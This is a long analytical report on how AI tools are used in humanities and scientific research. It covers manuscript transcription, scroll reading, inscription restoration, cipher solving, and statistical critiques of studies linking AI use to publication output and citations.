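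The Notre-Dame registers are a less clear case. The historian Julie Claustre, who leads the project, told AFP that transcribing their 14,600 pages by hand would take "several decades". If that means 30 years of one person's work, ten trained readers could finish in three. Machine learning makes the project much cheaper, and perhaps possible for a team that could not have hired ten readers. A project to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts is nearly 700 times as large, and no humanities budget could pay for that work by hand.

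The price of running the software is no longer a serious obstacle, though checking the results costs far more. Generative History put the cost of Gemini 3 Pro at about one cent a page, or roughly $100,000 for 10 million pages. The Transkribus prices in *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) work out at 5 to 11 cents a page.

### Reading a scroll without opening it

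The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in the Roman town of Herculaneum into brittle lumps of carbon. Attempts to open one of them, PHerc. 1667, in the 19th and 20th centuries destroyed its outer layers. In June 2026 researchers announced that they had read what was left without touching it. Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) describes how they scanned the scroll with high-resolution X-rays, traced the rolled-up sheet through the scan and flattened it digitally. Machine learning then brought out faint traces of ink.

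The surviving sheet is about 1.4 metres long and contains the lower parts of roughly 22 columns of Greek. The text is a treatise on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. It has many gaps because the method cannot recover writing from lost papyrus.

A network trained to find ink might also find letters that are not there. The best evidence against this comes from another scroll, which the project had partly read with machine learning in 2023. A sharper scan later made the ink directly visible in the X-ray data, and it matched the earlier reading.

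Machine learning comes closer to being a performance requirement for reading the Herculaneum scrolls than for anything else in the humanities, since the older method destroyed the scrolls. Better scanners may make the ink easier to detect with simpler software. The scholars who edit and interpret the Greek depend on a neural network indirectly, though they do not have to run one themselves. They may soon have much more to read, because the project has put its data and code online and offered a new $1 million prize (Balmer, 2026, *Complete text of carbonised Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*).

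### Restoring and dating Latin inscriptions

Historians restore a damaged inscription by looking for parallels, other inscriptions with similar wording or from a similar setting. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduced Aeneas, a program that automates this search. The program converts each inscription into a list of numbers that represents its wording, date and place, then retrieves the inscriptions with the most similar numbers from a collection of more than 176,000. It also suggests missing letters, a date and a Roman province.

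When an inscription has a gap of up to ten characters, the correct restoration is among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. A historian still has to choose from the list. Aeneas identifies the right province out of 62 in 72% of cases, and its dates are on average within 13 years of historians' dates. If historians have misdated a whole group of inscriptions, Aeneas has probably learned the same mistake, and the 13-year figure would not show it.

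DeepMind tested Aeneas with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions. The historians first worked alone, then with either the parallels Aeneas had found or both the parallels and its predictions. When they restored text alone, their character error rate was 39%, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. With the predictions it fell to 21%, which was also better than Aeneas did by itself. AIhub's *AI for the ancient world* (2025) reports that historians working with Aeneas were also best at identifying where inscriptions came from, and that Aeneas performs less well for some regions and periods.

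This is fairly good evidence that the program helps, although its developers ran the test. Historians who don't use it will probably restore some texts less accurately. But even with its help, the historians in the test got about one character in five wrong, so a careful editor would still mark many restorations as uncertain.

Aeneas cannot settle a dispute when the evidence supports both sides. Historians disagree about when the emperor Augustus wrote the account of his own achievements. The program gave a small peak of probability at 10 to 1 BC and a larger one at AD 10 to 20, which match the two dates historians already favoured.

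### Breaking old ciphers

In autumn 2026, people using general language models solved dozens of historical ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that he gave the model one blurry scan. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, two jobs normally done by different specialists.

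Codebreakers could probably have solved this letter without AI. The Straits Times reports that the work might have taken weeks without digital tools, and Church said that historians had "more important problems to solve". Stronger evidence of a need for AI comes from Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. He told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. One codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Anyone hoping to solve a well-known cipher first now has little chance without AI, though some ciphers remain unsolved because too little related material exists.

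Short ciphers are hard to verify, because a wrong key can produce sensible words by luck. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and it takes roughly 28 letters of English to rule out all but one. More complicated ciphers need longer messages. In September, *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but a reader posted a link to a document disputing the solution. Historians can be more confident in a solution if the same key makes sense of an entire long letter.

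### The dispute over computational literary studies

A transcription or a decoded letter has a right answer, at least in principle, but literary interpretation usually does not. Scholars disagree about what statistics can contribute to interpretation. Researchers in computational literary studies look for patterns across many texts, often by counting words or training a model to distinguish one group of texts from another, such as detective stories from other fiction.

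In *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019), the literary scholar Nan Z. Da re-examined published studies and tried to reproduce some of their results. She concluded that the field's only reliable findings were obvious. She blamed statistical errors and, more fundamentally, a mismatch between word counts and what critics want to know.

*Critical Inquiry*, which had published the article, held an online forum about it. Several of the scholars Da had criticised replied that she had made technical mistakes of her own and judged a whole field by a few papers. Katherine Bode, who had her own doubts about such work, objected that Da had defined the field too narrowly. The definition left out, for example, research that uses machine learning to find passages for people to interpret.

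Re-analysis can settle whether a result is reliable only for the study in question. Da's objection to word counts depends partly on the tools, which have changed. In 2023 Ted Underwood, one of the scholars she had criticised, asked the language model GPT-4 to estimate how much time passes in extracts from novels. Its estimates agreed with readers' almost as closely as readers agreed with each other, and much more closely than those of an older word-counting model. Critics can now measure some features of a story that word counts miss. They still have to show that the measurements lead to a worthwhile interpretation, and a critic writing about one novel can read it instead of using a model.

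### Rapid growth, few papers

*When AI Meets Science* found that AI use in the arts and humanities grew twelvefold between 2005 and 2024, but the share of papers using it remained below 1%. If the share had reached 1%, it would have started at about 0.08%, or one paper in 1,200. Growth averaged about 14% a year, and at that rate the share would take 18 years to rise from 1% to 10%. It could get there sooner, since recent growth has been faster.

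Scholars in the humanities may depend on AI indirectly more often than they use it directly. A historian who types a name into a database of old newspapers is searching text that a program has transcribed. If she reads the articles and cites them in the usual way, her abstract and footnotes may not show that she relied on the program.

Surveys provide little evidence on whether humanities scholars need machine learning. *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research* (2025) received 99 complete responses from self-identified digital humanists. It recruited them through social media and specialist mailing lists and asked mainly about disclosing AI use, so it cannot show how many humanities scholars use AI.

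Historians disagree about the value of machine learning. *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice* (Fox, 2026) argues that generative models are reshaping historical scholarship, while *Generative AI and the Work of History* (Heppler, 2025) argues that they are inadequate for certain kinds of research because they cannot understand context or ambiguity. A Simpson Center committee report on AI and historians (2026) states that "opting out" is "not an option" but recommends caution about explicit use of AI tools.

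### What humanities careers reward

The evidence on hiring and promotion is old and not directly about machine learning. In a 2006 report by the Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature in the United States, almost 89% of departments at doctoral universities rated a monograph, a specialist book on one subject, as important or very important for tenure. About 41% had never evaluated a peer-reviewed article in electronic form. Departments have surely become more used to digital work since then. But as long as they give most weight to books, machine learning can help a career mainly by letting a scholar finish a book sooner or base it on a larger archive.

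Historians' professional standards for AI are still developing. In 2025 the American Historical Association set up a two-year committee to propose guidelines or standards on AI in research and publication, according to its page *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications*. The committee's stated purpose is to explore what the tools mean for historians, and does not include making their use a condition of employment.

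## Do researchers who use AI get ahead because of it?

AI probably helps some researchers get ahead, but much less than the best-known figures suggest. In one large study, natural scientists who had used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who had not. When the study compared scientists with similar early careers, the difference fell to about 10%. Even that may overstate AI's effect, because scientists who publish a lot are more likely to have at least one AI paper, whether or not AI helped them.

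### Three times the papers

The three-fold figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Hao, Xu, Li and Evans published in *Nature* in January 2026. They collected 41.3 million English-language papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

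They found the AI papers by training two copies of BERT, an early language model, one on titles and one on abstracts, and averaging the results. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The program then identified other journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, whose papers served as examples for a second round of training. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, three to a paper. The program had an F1 score of 0.875 against the majority's labels.

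The program identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. At that rate, a random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers. The F1 score is therefore either based on very few cases or comes from a sample with a higher share of AI papers, which would make the program look more precise than it is on the full collection. If the program wrongly flagged one in 500 ordinary papers, about 82,000 of the 310,957 would be false positives.

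AI use grew quickly in all six fields. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of papers using AI rose about 11-fold in geology, the slowest, and 52-fold in biology, the fastest. The share of researchers using AI rose even more, 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics.

The table shows the main differences that Hao and colleagues found. The first three rows are relative to researchers or papers without AI.

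| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per researcher per year | 3.02 | 1 |
| Citations per researcher per year | 4.84 | 1 |
| Citations per paper per year | 1.99 | 1 |
| Junior scientists who become project leaders | 45% | About 40% |
| Average time to become a project leader | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| Junior scientists per team | 1.99 | 2.89 |
| Established scientists per team | 3.58 | 4.01 |

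### Leading a project sooner

Hao and colleagues treated the last author of a paper as the project's leader, which is the usual convention in the natural sciences. They called scientists junior until they first appeared in that position. Using 2.3 million careers, they modelled the share of future leaders who are still junior after t years as e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which people become leaders. The average wait is then:

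average wait = 1/λ + 1

The average includes an extra year because it covers only waits of more than one year. The fitted rates were 0.158 for AI users and 0.130 for the others, which gives the 1.37-year difference.

This is weak evidence that AI speeds up careers. Hao and colleagues counted a scientist as an AI user if they had ever published an AI paper, so a scientist may have become a leader years before publishing one. AI users probably also started their careers more recently, since AI papers used to be rare. Someone who first published in 2012 and became a leader by 2022 took at most ten years, but someone who started in 1992 could have taken thirty.

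Suppose waits to become a leader follow an exponential distribution with a true average of eight years for both generations. Among researchers who became leaders by 2022, the average wait would be 4.0 years for those who started in 2012 and 7.3 years for those who started in 1992. Hao and colleagues describe no adjustment for starting year. They also say they excluded people who were still publishing after 2022, which would remove many of the most successful careers.

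AI papers also have smaller teams, with an average of 5.6 authors compared with 6.9 for other papers. Because each paper has one last author, the smaller teams have roughly 24% more last-author positions per person, so more people would count as leaders even if nobody's job had changed.

The difference in the chance of becoming a leader is also uncertain. Hao and colleagues report p-values below 0.2 in four of the six fields, but the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

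### How prolific authors become AI users

The rule that one AI paper makes someone an AI user causes a larger problem for the comparison of output. If a share p of all papers use AI, and these papers are spread among authors at random, an author of n papers has this chance of counting as a user:

P(at least one AI paper) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance rises steeply with the number of papers:

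| Papers by the author | Chance of counting as an AI user |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 87% |

Suppose 1,000 scientists have careers of equal length, and 900 of them write 2 papers each while 100 write 40. If each paper has a 2% chance of using AI, about 36 of the first group and 55 of the second will have at least one AI paper. These 91 "AI users" average 25 papers each, and the other 909 scientists average 3.9. The users publish 6.5 times as much even though AI has not raised their output. If the share of AI papers is 0.75%, as in Hao and colleagues' data, the ratio is still 5.5.

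These 1,000 scientists are invented. Real AI papers are concentrated among fewer authors, which weakens the effect, but the example shows that a ratio of three could arise without any benefit from AI.

The way AI users are identified may add to the problem. Every author of an AI paper counts as a user, so the head of a large laboratory with dozens of papers counts even if a student trained the neural network for just one of them. The classifier also makes mistakes, and someone with 100 papers is far more likely than someone with two to have a paper wrongly flagged as using AI.

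### What remains after matching

Hao and colleagues tried to allow for the possibility that productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI. They first repeated the comparison among people who had published every year for at least five or ten years. They then matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar records up to that point but never used it.

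| Scientists compared | Papers per year, AI users relative to others | Citations per year, AI users relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.02 | 4.84 |
| Published for at least five years in a row | 2.40 | 3.88 |
| Published for at least ten years in a row | 2.41 | 4.31 |
| Similar records in the first three years, compared in year ten | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Looking only at researchers who publish every year excludes people who wrote a paper or two and left research, but it does not solve the counting problem. Within this group, those with the most papers are still the most likely to have one that uses AI.

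Matching reduces the users' lead far more, from 202% to 9.6% in output and from 384% to 24% in citations. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern among scientists who adopted AI in their fifth year. The matched figures describe early adopters at one point in their careers, so they are not strictly comparable with the averages for all scientists. Still, they suggest that most of the original gap reflects who uses AI and how the study counts them.

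The matched comparison may also be biased. Its control group consists of scientists who *never* published an AI paper. If 2% of papers used AI at random, a scientist who wrote 40 more papers after year three would have a 55% chance of writing at least one AI paper and so being excluded from the control group. The group therefore loses many of its most productive members, which makes the AI users look better. The scientists may also have differed in ways the matching did not cover, such as laboratory funding. Errors in the classifier make any real benefit look smaller, because some of the scientists it labels as AI users are not.

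The advantage varied by region and gender. In North America and the Asia-Pacific region, AI users were less likely than non-users to leave research, but the difference was much smaller in Africa and South America. It was also smaller for women than for men. If AI does help careers, the benefit may depend on colleagues, money and other things that the publication records do not show.

Hao and colleagues interpret the matched results as a sign that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but they also write that "we cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact". Published criticism of their career results seems scarce. A blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), advises readers to treat the numbers as context-specific.

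### A dispute over the same flaw

In 2025 Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers posted more preprints after they started using language models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) gives the increase as 36% to 60%, depending on the archive. Kusumegi's team assumed that each researcher started using a language model in the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts as partly machine-written.

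Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule can show an increase even when average output hasn't changed. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, and months without flagged papers tend to have few papers. If a detector flags 20% of papers at random and output varies randomly around a steady average, the month before the first flag will have 20% fewer papers than usual. The return to normal output then looks like a 25% rise.

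They tested this on 100,000 simulated authors whose output did not depend on language models. The method produced a statistically significant increase in 99.8% of tests, compared with 4.9% when the adoption dates were random. They then returned to real preprints and replaced the detector with a meaningless rule that flagged any abstract containing a common word such as "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to increase by about 45%, almost the same as the 43% they found with a real detector.

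In August, the original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that the flaw is real but too small to explain their result. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, they found a smaller increase than with the detector. The difference was about 13% of output. They also identified LLM users from those users' 2023 papers and compared the same people's output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. It rose by 17%, whereas the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. That comparison has no control group, so a general increase in submissions could explain part of the 17% rise.

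Kusumegi and colleagues' most cautious estimate is an increase of 7%. It compares new users of language models with researchers who had not yet used one, some of whom would do so later. They regard this estimate as a lower bound on the association, but they do not claim that language models caused the increase. Researchers may start using a language model because they already have several papers to write.

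This dispute is about writing with language models, but it is also relevant to Hao and colleagues' headline figures. Their method is more vulnerable to the counting problem because it compares people who ever published an AI paper with people who never did, regardless of when the first one appeared. In both cases, the estimated advantage shrinks a lot when the researchers use a fairer comparison.

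### The same people before and after

Following the same scientists over time avoids comparing productive people with unproductive ones. Jian Gao and Dashun Wang did this in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, which covers 74.6 million papers up to 2019. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. They compared the hit rates of scientists with at least ten papers, including at least three on AI, before and after each scientist's first AI paper.

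On average, the hit rate rose immediately after the first AI paper, although women and researchers from under-represented ethnic groups appeared to gain less. Because hits are defined within a field and year, a general rise in citations cannot explain the change. But requiring three AI papers for inclusion may exaggerate the benefit. Researchers may give up if their first attempt fails, and so never enter the sample. Those whose first AI paper attracts many citations have good reason to write two more. Gao and Wang describe their analyses as correlational.

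*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) compared authors whose papers show many signs of AI writing with matched authors whose papers show few. The two groups already differed before 2023, and the differences then widened more quickly. ChatGPT might have caused the faster widening, but it cannot have caused the earlier differences.

The gain in papers from a specific tool can be very small. The study commissioned for the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 published only 2.5% more papers than matched colleagues. Together, the better comparisons suggest an increase in output of between a few per cent and perhaps 20%, but none fully separates the effect of AI from people's reasons for adopting it.

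### Do AI papers attract more citations?

The evidence for a citation advantage is more consistent. *When AI Meets Science* also found one in almost every field. Ding and colleagues studied individual papers from 2004 to 2024, including 697,551 that use AI and 430,165 that do not. They compared papers from the same field and year and controlled for the length of the reference list, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, and whether the paper appeared in a journal or at a conference.

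With these adjustments, AI papers were 8.9 percentage points more likely to be among the top tenth of their field by citations after three years, and 9.6 points more likely after ten. Without them, the three-year gap was only 3.9 points (32.2% of AI papers against 28.3% of the others), so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the adjustments. Both shares are far above 10% because the filters left an unusually well-cited sample.

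The advantage also depends on how researchers use AI. The three-year advantage was 12.0 points for papers that adapt an AI model to a new problem and 7.5 points for papers that apply an existing one.

Ding and colleagues did not adjust for the authors' earlier records. If well-known scientists are more likely to use AI, their papers would attract more citations anyway. Readers may also cite an AI paper to reuse its method, which makes the paper useful but does not show that its findings are better than a conventional study's.

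### Has the citation advantage shrunk?

It is not clear whether the advantage has shrunk as AI has spread. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were more cited in each of three periods (before 2015, from 2015 to 2022, and since 2023), but they do not report whether the gap narrowed. Papers from the last period have also had little time to be cited.

Gao and Wang found a larger advantage in disciplines that use AI less. We would expect this if the advantage fades with adoption, but they compared different disciplines rather than following each one over time. AI papers in a discipline such as history may stand out for reasons other than their rarity. The data also end in 2019, before the most rapid growth in AI use.

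Hao and colleagues also compared AI with nanotechnology, another new technology that spread across many fields. Nanotechnology papers were cited more than others at first, but their yearly citations fell to the normal level as they aged. AI papers kept their lead even decades after publication. This comparison follows papers as they age, so it does not show whether new AI papers will still be cited more than others once everyone is writing them.

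AI papers' advantage over the average paper in their field must eventually disappear as AI use spreads, because only 5% of papers can be in the top 5%. If AI papers make up 1% of a field, all of them could be in the top 5%. If they make up half, at most 10% of them can be, and if every paper uses AI, exactly 5% are. However, their advantage over the remaining papers without AI could last.

### More citations, fewer topics

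Scientists who gain from AI may also be crowding into the same subjects. To test this, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for papers on related subjects. The numbers place the paper at a point in an abstract space. For each field, the team drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their centre and measured what they call knowledge extent:

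KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the centre, and KE is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers. Its abstract goes further and says that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. But only 0.75% of papers used AI, so science as a whole could have stayed just as broad.

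The measure also has weaknesses. A single unusual paper determines the distance in each sample, although Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers were less evenly spread by a second measure. AI papers also share a technical vocabulary, so two papers that use neural networks, one to study tumours and the other to study rocks, may appear closer together than their subjects warrant.

Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Across 1,883 topics, the correlation between AI use and the abundance of data rose from 0.24 in the first period to 0.43 in the last. Funding and earlier citations showed almost no correlation with AI use. But the team estimated the abundance of data from how often titles and abstracts contain words such as "dataset", and AI papers probably use such words more often than other papers.

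Their second main result concerns the papers that cite an AI paper. If n papers cite the same work, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among them. Follow-on engagement is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other:

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

where k is the number of pairs with such a citation. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20%. The value was 22% lower for papers that cite AI work, which would mean seven citations among the ten papers instead of nine. Hao and colleagues infer that AI papers attract "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

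Part of that difference may come from how engagement is calculated. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n, while the number of papers an author can cite is limited. If ten papers each cite one other paper in the group, engagement is at most 22%, but if twenty papers do so, it is at most 11%. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year, so they would tend to score lower even if their readers behaved in the same way. Hao and colleagues describe no comparison of papers with equal numbers of citations. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other work. This could lower engagement too, because people in distant fields have less reason to cite each other.

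Ding and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. AI papers in their study were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of sources. They acknowledge that this may be largely mechanical, since a paper that applies a computer-vision program to cells has to cite both biology and computer science. The two results are compatible, because many papers that each pair a biological question with the same kind of network can each combine unusual sources and still be very similar to one another.

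Other evidence on narrowing is mixed. AI papers cluster in fewer topics than other papers in the same field, as the Barcelona team found, but studies of AlphaFold disagree about whether it leads biologists towards new proteins or familiar ones. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much papers overlapped in wording before and after 2022, whether or not the papers used AI. The diversity of wording stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, as researchers converged on deep learning and generative AI. It also fell in the health and life sciences, and faster after 2022, but much of the similarity there came from standard formats and publishers' boilerplate.

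### An advantage or a requirement?

Whether the advantage of using AI amounts to a requirement to use it depends partly on how many other researchers use it. Suppose papers in a field average ten citations each, this average never changes, and a paper that uses AI always receives twice as many citations as one that doesn't. If a share s of papers use AI, a paper without it receives 10 / (1 + s) citations.

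| Share of papers using AI | Citations with AI | Citations without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0 |
| 1% | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 5.0 |

The first researchers to adopt AI almost double their citations, while other researchers' citations barely change. Once nearly everyone has adopted it, users are back to about ten citations each, where they started, but anyone who abstains has lost half. In such a field, AI could be a career requirement even if it did not improve a single result, because researchers who stopped using it would lose citations.

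Real fields will not follow the table exactly. If AI leads to better research, scientists may cite more work in total, or new journals and grants may appear. The two-to-one ratio may also shrink once AI papers are no longer new. The example's fixed total fits permanent posts better, because a department with one vacancy can hire only one person, however many papers the applicants have written.

Aiken and co-authors (2026) argue in an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that this pressure already exists. They write that "publish or perish" incentives reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive whatever its effect on research quality. Their argument explains why scientists might feel they have to use AI, but it does not show how much those who refuse have lost.

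Based on the table, researchers who don't use AI should still lose few citations in most fields. They lose about 1% when 1% of papers use AI, and about 9% when 10% do. There is also no sign in Hao and colleagues' career data that people who don't use AI are shut out of the natural sciences. About 40% of junior scientists who never used it went on to lead a project, compared with 45% of those who did, and part of that gap may come from advantages the users had before they adopted AI.

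## Have language models made AI harder to avoid?

Language models have made AI harder to avoid because they help with work that almost every researcher does, such as reading, writing and programming. By the end of 2025, most biomedical papers showed signs of their use. In most fields, researchers can still manage without them, though they may lose some time. In mathematics, where models can now do much of the research itself, mathematicians who didn't use them were probably at a serious disadvantage by autumn 2026.

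### A tool for every field

Earlier machine learning entered science one field at a time. As Jedlička explains, the older systems needed extensive training and rarely worked on problems other than the one they were built for. For example, economists could not use a network trained to outline cells for their own research.

A language model comes trained, so the user only has to type a request. The same model can summarise an article, find the mistake in a program, translate a paragraph and suggest a statistical test. Users still need to know enough to notice a wrong answer. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (Springer Nature, 2026) reports that general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all mentions when researchers were asked which AI tools they used.

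Language models also make specialised machine learning easier to adopt, because they can write the code that trains or runs it. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a Google study of 15 million exchanges with its Gemini models, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, alongside specialised models for predictions and classification within their field. For a few tasks, such as reading old English handwriting, a general model can replace the specialised one.

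*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer.

### Estimating use from excess words

Few papers state that a language model helped to write them, but models overuse certain words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used this to estimate how many abstracts a model had altered. They counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found 379 style words, such as "delves" and "crucial", that had suddenly become more common. For each word they extended the trend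 from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024 without language models. The calculation is then a subtraction:

excess = observed share of abstracts − expected share

In 2024 the word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so language models had probably altered at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a group raises this minimum. A group of ten common words gave an excess of 13.4 points, and a separate group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

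The true share must be higher, for two reasons. Some altered abstracts contain none of the words, and others contain a word that the author would have used anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second problem. Let O be the observed share of papers with a marker word, E the expected share without language models, β the share of papers written with a model's help, and M the share of those papers that contain the word. Then:

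O = (1 − β)E + βM

Solving for β gives (O − E) / (M − E). Nobody knows M, but it cannot exceed 1, so:

β ≥ (O − E) / (1 − E)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 percentage points, but the new formula gives a lower bound of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then searched for the group of words with the highest reliable bound. Nearly every paper contained at least one word from that group, so M was close to 1 and they treated the bound as an estimate of β. They applied the method to 1.19 million open-access papers.

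| Biomedical papers from | Signs of AI in the abstract | Signs of AI anywhere in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9% | 19% |
| 2024 | 31% | 52% |
| 2025 | 53% | 77% |
| December 2025 | 68% | 89% |

These figures include light editing, so they do not mean that models wrote 89% of biomedical papers. In passages of equal length, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

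The estimates also depend on how people would write if they did not use language models. In one version of the analysis, 83% of papers contained at least one marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. The expected share for 2025 without model use was about 84%, which gives an estimate that 68% of authors used a model. If researchers had picked up marker words from their reading, so that 90% of papers would have contained one without direct use of a model, the estimate would drop to 50%.

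The newest figures cover only biomedicine, and comparisons between fields are older. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, compared real papers with text they had generated with a language model. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, used a different method on papers from four publishers and found that use varied widely between fields and was higher at lower-ranked institutions than at elite ones.

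| Field | Date | Estimated share of papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | September 2024 | About 9% | Liang and colleagues |
| Computer science | September 2024 | Up to 22% | Liang and colleagues |
| Computational biology and bioinformatics | 2024 | At least 20% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Many fields, four publishers | 2025 | 57% | Siler |
| Biomedicine | December 2025 | 89% | Holzwarth and colleagues |

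The table does not rank the fields, because the dates and methods differ. For biomedical abstracts in 2024, the simple excess gave 13.5% and the newer method gave 31%, although the two studies used somewhat different collections of papers.

Estimates vary even more by country. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for those from the United Kingdom. Researchers who work in a second language have more to gain from help with their English. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also be better at spotting and deleting the telltale words. If so, the real gap is smaller.

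### Who publishes more after adopting a language model?

If language models make writing faster, their users should publish more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2.1 million preprints posted to three online archives between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022 and compared word frequencies before and after. They used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract a model had altered, and counted an abstract as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 10%.

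The team then followed 505,350 researchers who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. It counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first AI-assisted preprint onward. The control group was researchers with no such preprint, each given a random "adoption" date. The team compared how monthly output changed in the two groups and left out core AI research, which was growing quickly anyway.

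| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields | +36% | +43% | +24% |
| Life sciences | +53% | +89% | Between +24% and +46% |
| Social sciences, law and humanities | +60% | +89% | +46% |

Names are a rough guide to someone's first language, and the programs that sorted them were correct about 85% of the time. The pattern still makes sense, because a researcher who struggles with English saves more time by using a language model than one who writes English easily.

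The size of the gains is doubtful. Renault and colleagues showed that dating adoption by the first flagged paper creates an apparent increase by itself, and Kusumegi's team later gave 7% as its most cautious estimate. The same flaw may exaggerate the difference between language groups. Groups that use language models more have more flagged papers, so their apparent gains will be larger even if the models help everyone equally. In the earlier example, flagging 20% of papers at random produced an apparent rise of 25%, but flagging 40% would produce a rise of 67%.

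### When good prose stops being a signal

Reviewers often take sophisticated writing as a sign of careful research. To see whether it still is one, Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract:

complexity = 1.015 × (words / sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores −34. A more complex abstract, with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word, scores −12.

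Among preprints without signs of AI, the more complex ones were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but the reverse was true among AI-assisted preprints. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The most complex AI-assisted abstracts may be those that authors left almost entirely to the model, and such authors may have taken less care over the research too, so these results do not show that using a language model makes research worse.

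Good writers therefore lose some of their advantage, whether or not they use AI. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may respond by relying more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would harm some of the researchers language models help most.

### What researchers say

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most researchers use AI, but the share depends on the question and on who answers. The table includes Springer Nature's survey, the Google survey and a reader poll from *Nature*'s *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals* (2026). It also includes a survey of social scientists by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), and a survey by the publisher Wiley, reported in Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality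 check”*.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
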